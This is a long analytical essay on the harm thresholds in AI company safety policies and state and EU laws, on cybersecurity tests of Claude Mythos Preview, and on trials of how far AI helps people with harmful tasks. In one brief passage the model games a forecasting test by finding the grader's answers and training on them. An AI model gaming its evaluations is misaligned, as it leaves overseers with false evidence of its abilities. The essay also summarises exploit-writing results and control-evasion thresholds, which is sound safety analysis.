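For new weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. In April, the Mythos Preview card described this threshold as damage "far beyond" COVID-19, so the company lowered the required severity within three months. The sabotage threshold covers acts that make a later global catastrophe much more likely, even if they harm no one directly and the catastrophe never happens.

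None of these four thresholds is about cyberattacks, the main danger Anthropic cited as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the restriction did not stem from the policy. The company addresses harms short of catastrophe through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

OpenAI sets a higher minimum level of harm than the one Anthropic uses for regulators. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new risks of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

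OpenAI treats an ability as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The novelty requirement is a test of marginal risk. Requiring measurability is sensible for a company that has to run tests, but it can exclude serious harm to a shared institution because nobody knows how to measure that harm.

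OpenAI then sorts models into two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could open "unprecedented new pathways". For example, a High model could help an amateur make a known pathogen, and a Critical model could help experts design a new kind. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Both levels refer to severe harm, so frequent small harms to users would not qualify a model for either.

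These definitions may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate document for regulators, which it published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code (OpenAI, 2026). That document keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

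Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it, but gives no number of victims. In September 2025 the company added a level for models that someone could misuse to manipulate many people, harmfully changing their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. By contrast, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

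### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical, and their main clauses match word for word.

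AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online collection of AI laws, shows how the definition works. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute in a material way to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

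- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Suppose a criminal gang asks a model to find a flaw in hospital software, then chooses the hospitals and directs the attack. Even if 60 patients died, the attack would seem to fall outside state law's definition of catastrophic risk, because people supervised it and the model did not evade anyone's control. A model's help to humans counts only when the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Much of the danger that Anthropic described for Mythos Preview came from people using the model to attack software, so a developer could have good reason to withhold a model even if its risks were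 not catastrophic under state law.

The laws also leave out risks from information that people could easily find without an AI model. This builds marginal risk into the definition, though only for information. A developer need not count the risk from a model repeating a published recipe for a poison, but might have to count the risk from a model helping someone correct a failed attempt to make it.

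The definition is also limited to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a much smaller program that makes fake nudes falls outside the laws no matter how many people it harms. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then require further laws.

The two imaginary releases from the previous section both kill ten people on average, but only one could count as a catastrophic risk under such a threshold. The ten-victim release is certain to kill ten users, so it can't meet a minimum of 51 deaths or injuries. The gamble will probably kill nobody, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. It could meet the definition if the disaster involved one of the listed kinds of conduct and a court considered the risk material.

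These laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include losing control of a model or having its weights stolen, if this causes the death or bodily injury of even one person. A break-in that injured nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, would have to qualify in some other way, for example if the model had deceived its developer and so materially increased catastrophic risk.

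The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. If a cyberattack cut a company's stock market value by $5 billion and damaged $10 million worth of equipment, only the $10 million would count. The act leaves people's rights under other laws intact but gives them no new right to sue a developer for violating the act.

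### The European Union and rules that protect one person

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act covers harms to institutions that the American states leave out, but is less clear about how large a harm must be.

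Unlike the RAISE Act, other laws cover harm to a single person. Most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the other subjects of state bills.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Their operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must include referring users at risk to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law applies regardless of how many people are harmed or how much computing power went into the model.

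Product liability law, which is older and broader, lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer, whether they were using the product or standing nearby. American courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product.

| Document | Harmed party | Minimum size | Can harms add up across incidents? | Do users count? |
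|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Humanity and global systems | No number, but the most severe harms | Not specified | Only as part of the public |
| Anthropic's definition for regulators | Anyone | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, as examples | Not for the example of 50 deaths; unclear for money | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Anyone | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Yes, in a large enough disaster |
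| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Anyone | No number, but severe harm | Not specified | Yes, in a large enough disaster |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Anyone, including property owners | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property | No | Yes, if one incident harms enough people |
| EU AI Act | The public, the market and society | No number, but a significant impact | Probably, if the risk spreads at scale | Yes |
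| California's SB 243 | Mainly the chatbot's user | One person | No need | Yes |
| Product liability | Anyone whom a defect injures | One person | No need | Yes |

### One suicide, 10,000 frauds and a loss of trust

Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night for months. The chatbot agrees with him that his life is hopeless, and he kills himself. One death is far below the minimums set by the companies and by the state definitions of catastrophic risk. Even if 60 users of the same chatbot killed themselves in 60 different homes, a court would probably count them as 60 incidents rather than one, and encouraging suicide is not among the listed kinds of conduct. The developer also might not have to report the man's death as a loss of control, since the chatbot may have worked as designed.

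SB 243 covers the case directly if the chatbot is a companion and its operator had no proper procedure. The man's family might also bring a product liability claim, as several families have done after similar deaths. Under the EU Act, one death would not be a systemic risk, but a model with millions of users that tends to encourage suicide might endanger public health. Regulators would still have to show that the danger was specific to highly capable models. It may not be, because much weaker chatbots can also agree with a desperate person.

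If a model impersonated people's relatives on the telephone and tricked 10,000 people into sending $5,000 each, the victims would lose $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold in the state laws. At $5,000 each, the model would have to defraud more than 200,000 people to pass that threshold, and 20 million to reach $100 billion, which is still below OpenAI's minimum.

The state laws cover this type of harm, because they list theft by false pretence and count money as property. But the model must act without meaningful human oversight, so the fraud might fall outside the definition if a gang wrote the scripts and chose the victims. It is also unclear whether a year of telephone calls counts as a single incident. A prosecutor could argue that it does if one command started all the calls, but this would be harder to argue if 300 unconnected gangs used the same model.

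Anthropic's definition for regulators is looser. It applies the words "single incident" to the 50 deaths but not to the $1 billion, so very widespread fraud might qualify. The EU Act could also treat such fraud as a systemic risk because of its effect on the market. Frauds worth $50 million would not clearly qualify under either reading.

The rules for individual victims offer limited help in this case. SB 243 covers AI companions, so it does not apply to impersonation. American product liability law generally compensates people for injuries and damaged property but not for purely financial losses, so most of the victims could not use it against the developer. They could sue the fraudsters under ordinary law if anyone found them, but a lawyer might cost more than the $5,000 each victim lost. The victims are easier to list and the harm is easier to count than in the other two cases, yet neither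 kind of rule covers this one.

In the last case, faked recordings become so common and convincing over ten years that juries stop trusting genuine ones. A man who filmed his own assault cannot get his attacker convicted, and a politician caught on tape taking a bribe says the tape is fake. The victims are not obvious, because few of the people affected can prove that a jury would have believed them ten years earlier.

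The state laws do not cover this loss of trust, because it involves no single incident and nobody can count 51 injuries from it. It would also be hard to fit into OpenAI's framework because, although the damage might be irreversible, it would be difficult to measure or to express in deaths or dollars. Google DeepMind's manipulation level comes closer to covering it, but that level concerns changing people's beliefs in particular situations rather than leaving them unsure what to believe.

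Anthropic's phrase about destabilising global systems could cover the loss of trust if courts and elections stopped working in many countries. But a model could cause this without reaching any of the policy's four thresholds. The EU Act is the most likely to cover the case, since its definition includes negative effects on society as a whole. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. But a regulator would have to show that the most capable models were responsible, even though people can make many fakes with smaller ones.

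### Whether the thresholds should be so high

Supporters of high thresholds can point out that a safety policy must leave most things out to be workable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announces "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most." Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important instead of covering every obligation. Staff who check whether a model helps people make biological weapons might miss cases of it if they also had to investigate every bad answer about medicine.

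A numerical threshold also makes a rule easier to enforce, because a company would find it harder to dispute that 70 people had died than that an attack was "serious". This advantage is smaller before a disaster, when the developer has to estimate possible deaths and must still decide what is foreseeable, what is material and what would count as a single incident.

The best reason for high thresholds is that markets and lawsuits work especially badly for enormous harms. A chatbot company that keeps hurting its users may lose customers and have to compensate their families. But strangers whom a cyberattack might kill cannot switch to a competitor, because they never used the model. Lawsuits may not deter the company either, since a firm with $50 billion in assets that causes $500 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it. Special rules for disasters would fill this gap, while other laws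 would continue to protect individuals.

But other laws do not always protect them, as the 10,000 frauds show. Illinois legislators introduced SB 315 as one of eight AI bills, and advocates called it only a first step, according to Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. A high threshold is much easier to defend if a legislature also passes laws against the smaller harms.

Critics can also object to who chose which harms count. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company safety policies as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Act. Legislators may have copied these policies because developers understood the risks best. But developers also have an interest in defining danger as something that has not happened yet, because this makes the harms their products already cause seem less important.

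The single-incident rule is the hardest part to justify. A model that led 60 users to suicide every year would harm more people than the state laws require for a catastrophe, but it would never qualify because each death would be a separate incident. This is close to the excuse that Parfit's torturers offered, except that here each act has a victim who dies. Legislators could fix this by basing the threshold on the total harm one model causes in a year.

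They would then have to work out which deaths the model had caused. If 100 million people use it and suicide kills 10 in every 100,000 people a year, about 10,000 users would die by suicide anyway. Another 60 deaths would be too few to distinguish from normal yearly variation, so investigators would have to read the users' conversations and judge each case. Tracing one large attack to one model is usually easier. This difference may justify a high threshold for the most expensive duties, but it is a weak reason not to collect reports of individual deaths. The same state laws already require such reports when a developer loses control of a model.

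## What tests of a model's abilities can show

Developers usually start with capability tests when they check whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety policies. These tests give the model a task and record whether it succeeds. Anthropic published many such results for Claude Mythos Preview. A British government institute then ran its own tests of the model, and a rival company checked whether cheaper models could do the same things. The results show a good deal about what Mythos Preview could do to software in April 2026, but much less about how many people it might have hurt.

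### Anthropic's own tests

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues ran the main tests at Anthropic and describe them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). One test used a set of flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor, had found in the web browser Firefox. A later version of Firefox had fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

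The system card for Mythos Preview makes the comparison look less dramatic. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five from each of 50 starting points, and nearly all the successful ones relied on the same two flaws. The 181 exploits therefore show that the model could reliably exploit a small number of flaws. Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited one. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed the two most-used flaws.

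The test was also easier than a real attack because it left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage when someone breaks into the browser. When Anthropic first reported the exploits by Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that the browser's other defences would have stopped them. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also produced exploits for browsers with all their defences switched on, sometimes with researchers' help. They gave no details because nobody had repaired the flaws yet.

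Other tests measured whether the model could find unknown flaws, which it could not have remembered from its training data. The researchers asked many copies of the model to search different files of a program. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many video services use. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

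A flaw's age shows that many people and automated tools have missed it, but not that it is dangerous. The OpenBSD flaw would let an attacker crash machines remotely, but Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

They also said that the model had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, a figure that was partly extrapolated. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of the reports and were within one level of it in 98 per cent.

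Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws had not been fixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can confirm that the company already had that file in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the fingerprints whether the reports are any good.

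### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

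The harder kind of test simulates an attack on a whole network. AISI built a mock company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI pointed out that its simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers also gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

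*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck could explain some of the improvement. The change was more striking on AISI's other simulated network, which includes industrial equipment. The April version never completed that attack, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

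This is a good reason to be careful with failed tests. A model that completes a task can clearly do it, but one that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools. AISI limited how much computing each attempt could use, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. The April version had also got stuck in the ordinary office part of the industrial network, so its failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment, and anyone reassured by it would have had to reconsider within about a month.

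### How many of the alerts are false

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an article on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how often the model flagged harmless code. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the model works alone or needs skilled people to sort through its mistakes.

In an invented example, a model checks 10,000 files, of which 100 (1 per cent) contain a serious flaw. It detects 95 per cent of the flawed files but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones.

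| | Flawed files | Sound files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the model's 590 alerts, or 16 per cent, identify real flaws. Most of the alerts are false, even though the model seems very accurate, because files without flaws are so much more common than flawed ones. A company could truthfully announce that its model had found 95 serious flaws without mentioning the 495 false alerts.

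Checking the alerts a second time can greatly increase the share that are real. If the second check had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 90 real flaws and 25 false alarms would remain, so 78 per cent of the remaining alerts would be real. Anthropic ran a second check, but with a copy of the same model, which might have repeated the first copy's mistakes.

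The contractors' 89 per cent figure does not answer Schneier's objection, because they saw only reports that had already passed Anthropic's own checks. The objection is weaker for errors in how a program handles memory, because an automatic tool can confirm them. Carlini and colleagues had not yet found a false alarm among the FFmpeg flaws they checked this way. They had no such tool for errors of logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. The objection does not apply to the 181 Firefox exploits, because a working exploit cannot be a false alarm.

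Anthropic gave a partial answer in May. By then, reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6 per cent were real, a far higher share than in the example. But only 62.4 per cent were both real and of high or critical severity, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real ones. The earlier figure of 89 per cent had made its severity ratings look more reliable. The new figures don't show how many false alarms the model's own checks had removed or how many flaws it had missed.

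The results can be much worse for a single program. On the blog daniel.haxx.se, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" flaws. After several hours of work, curl's security team concluded that one was a real flaw of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to calculate a rate from, but they show that maintainers can lose time to false alarms whether or not they chose to use the model.

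### What small public models could reproduce

Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools and so competes with Anthropic in this area, argued that much of the work did not need Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports giving small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

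Fort also gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one correctly accepted it every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that flags both the broken and the repaired version has not shown that it can tell them apart. Fort acknowledged that such a model would overwhelm maintainers with false reports, and said that curl stopped paying people who found flaws because of reports like these.

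*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Aisle had told the models which code to look at and what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Finding a flaw in one short piece of code is much easier than finding the right piece among thousands of files, and checking only that piece avoids most of the false alarms that a full search would produce.

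Aisle then tried a full search, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A simple program sent roughly 35,000 FreeBSD files, one at a time, to one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of possible flaws passed the program's own checks. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from other AI tools, and reported several real bugs to FreeBSD's developers, who confirmed some of them. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

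Aisle showed that small public models can find some unknown flaws in major software if skilled people sort the results, but not that the models can write working exploits. Its models suggested ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but nobody ran their suggestions, whereas Mythos Preview had produced a working exploit. Fort himself says the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from beginning to end.

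In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) went further and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Aisle's experiments don't show this, because they didn't compare how many flaws each model would find in the same software with the same amount of human help. Even if Schneier is right, Mythos Preview differed more from earlier models in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

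### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as a leap, but sceptics think it mostly continued a trend. In his first article, Schneier doubted that the model was unique and noted that OpenAI had also held back a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Fort points out that Aisle had been using various models since mid-2025 to find flaws in important software, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

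How much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 depends on the test. It produced about 90 times as many Firefox exploits, but completed only 38 per cent more steps of AISI's simulated attack. In a public test in which models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent.

Steady progress can look sudden when a test counts only complete successes. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will complete all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time. A better model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete all ten about 60 per cent of the time, roughly a hundred times as often. But an attacker needs the complete exploit, so a gradual improvement in skill can still produce a sudden increase in danger.

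AISI's long-term measurements offer some support to both sides. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview substantially exceeded even the faster trend. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded it too, which suggests that the jump was not unique to Anthropic. It was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump.

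### When the tests become too easy

A test is of little use for judging a model that gets everything right. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 exercises from a public set of security competitions, ten times each, and it solved them all every time. A much stronger model would get the same score. For cybersecurity, Anthropic could test the model on real software instead, where there are always harder problems.

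Replacements were harder to find in other areas. The system card says that Anthropic's assessments of what its models can do increasingly rely on "subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results." For example, the company had to judge whether Mythos Preview could greatly speed up AI research, which is a threshold in its policy. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so they could no longer settle the question.

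Anthropic therefore relied more on its staff's judgment. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it could do so after three more months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it did not do so. It decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic said it was less confident of this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

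The conclusion may well be right, since people who use a model every day learn things that a test can miss. But outsiders can't rerun the impressions of Anthropic's staff as they could a test, and the company has an interest in the answer. The outside testers provided some check, but they had little time for the longest research tasks.

Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. In one test of research skill, Mythos Preview was supposed to build a forecasting program, but it found the answers that the grader would use and trained the program on them. Anthropic noticed this and excluded the affected trials, which would otherwise have inflated the model's score.

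### From a capable model to an injured person

A model's ability to write an exploit does not mean that someone will be harmed. At least five more things have to happen before a cyberattack using the model hurts a hospital patient, for example.

| Step | What has to happen | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An attacker gets hold of the model | Nothing |
| Intent | The attacker wants to use it for harm | Nothing, since the testers told the model to attack |
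| Target | The attacker reaches a hospital whose software has the flaw | The software was real, but AISI's networks were simulations |
| Defence | The attack gets past the hospital's other protections | Some protections built into software, but no human defenders |
| Repair | The attack comes before the hospital installs a repair | How fast the model works, but not how fast hospitals do |

Access depends mainly on the developer's decisions, so restricting the model was an attempt to prevent harm at this step. Tests can show that access would matter more than usual. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. This anecdote is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that the model could enable more people to carry out an attack.

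The tests give mixed evidence about how well defences work. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and could use some of them to take full control of a machine where it already had an ordinary account. But after several thousand searches it had failed to break into a Linux machine from outside, because Linux has several layers of protection. A hospital may also have staff who watch for intruders, and none of the published tests included such staff.

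Repair may be the most important step. Carlini and colleagues note that much real damage comes from flaws that software makers have already fixed, because many organisations are slow to install the fix. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model could do this within hours of a flaw becoming public, instead of weeks. An organisation that takes a month to install fixes would then be exposed for nearly the whole month.

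Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 hospitals that run the same flawed program. If 900 have installed the fix and the defences of another 95 stop the attack, it succeeds at five. If only 500 have installed the fix and the defences of another 400 stop the attack, it succeeds at 100. The exploit and the model's laboratory score are the same in both cases, so a developer that wants to estimate the harm needs evidence about hospitals as well as about its model. The developer also can't dismiss the danger just because any one attack will probably fail, since the gang needs only a few of the 1,000 to succeed.

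The people at risk in this example are patients, most of whom have never used Mythos Preview. More generally, the tests imply a danger to anyone who depends on unrepaired software. Some of these statistical victims use AI models, but that is not why they are in danger. They usually cannot repair the software themselves because a hospital, bank or electricity company runs it.

Some of the people at risk are harder to protect than others. Schneier points out in his first article that AI models do best with software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and operating systems. The model is probably worse at finding flaws in medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. Patients with an unusual medical device may still be at risk, because an attacker who knows the device well could supply the knowledge that the model lacks, while the device's manufacturer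 may have no access to the model.

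## What a release adds to existing danger

Cyberattacks already endangered hospital patients before Mythos Preview existed, so the figure a developer needs is the marginal risk of its release. For a single kind of harm, the calculation is:

marginal risk = (probability of the harm with the release − probability without it) × size of the harm

Suppose a cyberattack would cost $1 billion, and its chance of happening in a given year is 2 per cent if a company withholds its model and 3 per cent if it releases the model. The expected annual harm is $20 million without the release and $30 million with it. The release is therefore responsible for only $10 million of the expected harm, because the other $20 million would exist without it.

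The company may not be able to prevent even the $10 million. If a rival is going to release an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards after four months, withholding avoids only about $3.3 million, assuming the extra risk is the same every month. If hospitals repaired enough software in those four months to halve the extra risk for the rest of the year, withholding would avoid about $6.7 million.

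The formula assumes that an attack would do the same damage with or without the release. If the model also increased the damage from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, the company would have to multiply each probability by the damage in that case before subtracting. The release would then add $25 million in expected damage.

### Six steps for comparing a release with what came before

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse. The assessor first identifies the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The assessor then describes how much of this misuse already happens without open models, and how society already defends against it. After that, the assessor looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how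 easily people could improve their defences in response, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two threats, as they stood in early 2024:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake nudes of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target celebrities and people they know |
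| Existing risk | Attackers already had free tools for this | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take images down, but the software runs on ordinary computers |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many real cases; non-experts could now make images of a chosen person |
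| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can remove versions made for this purpose |
| Main assumption | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The conclusion about software is out of date because it was about models far weaker than Mythos Preview. Its underlying assumption, that the danger depends on whether defenders have better tools than attackers, is still useful. If it holds, a developer can reduce the danger by giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing.

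Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The studies of cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient) gave no evidence of marginal risk. For example, the biological weapons study showed that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

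They think these gaps explain why the debate was so contentious, because researchers who seemed to disagree had often covered different steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with the tools people already have.

Even a complete assessment would not be enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps leave out the benefits of a release and cover only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

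### Trials of AI help in biology

The most direct evidence for the fourth step comes from trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without one. Researchers usually divide participants into two groups at random, let both use the internet, give only one group an AI model, and compare the results.

Two early trials tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. In one, a study for the research organisation RAND titled *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams wrote plans with or without AI. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically detectable difference between the two groups. The experts judged none of the plans viable, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a forum post about the study.

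The other trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some critics objected to a correction OpenAI applied when testing for significance. Walsh also notes that both trials tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything with it.

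*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory instead. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

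Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show manual techniques.

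Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the success rate by about a quarter, or it might more than double it. An unplanned analysis deserves less trust because researchers who have seen the data can choose, even unintentionally, a method that shows an effect.

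AI helped novices much more when they worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved programming problems. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The two trials used overlapping sets of models, so differences between models probably do not explain the gap between 4.16 here and 1.4 in the laboratory trial. A more likely reason is that knowing the right answer is only part of laboratory work. A developer who relied on the computer trial alone could greatly overestimate what novices would manage in practice.

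Anthropic has run several trials of its own. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts that found no significant uplift. In a later trial, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to protect Opus 4 more strictly, but they criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually able participant can change the ratio considerably.

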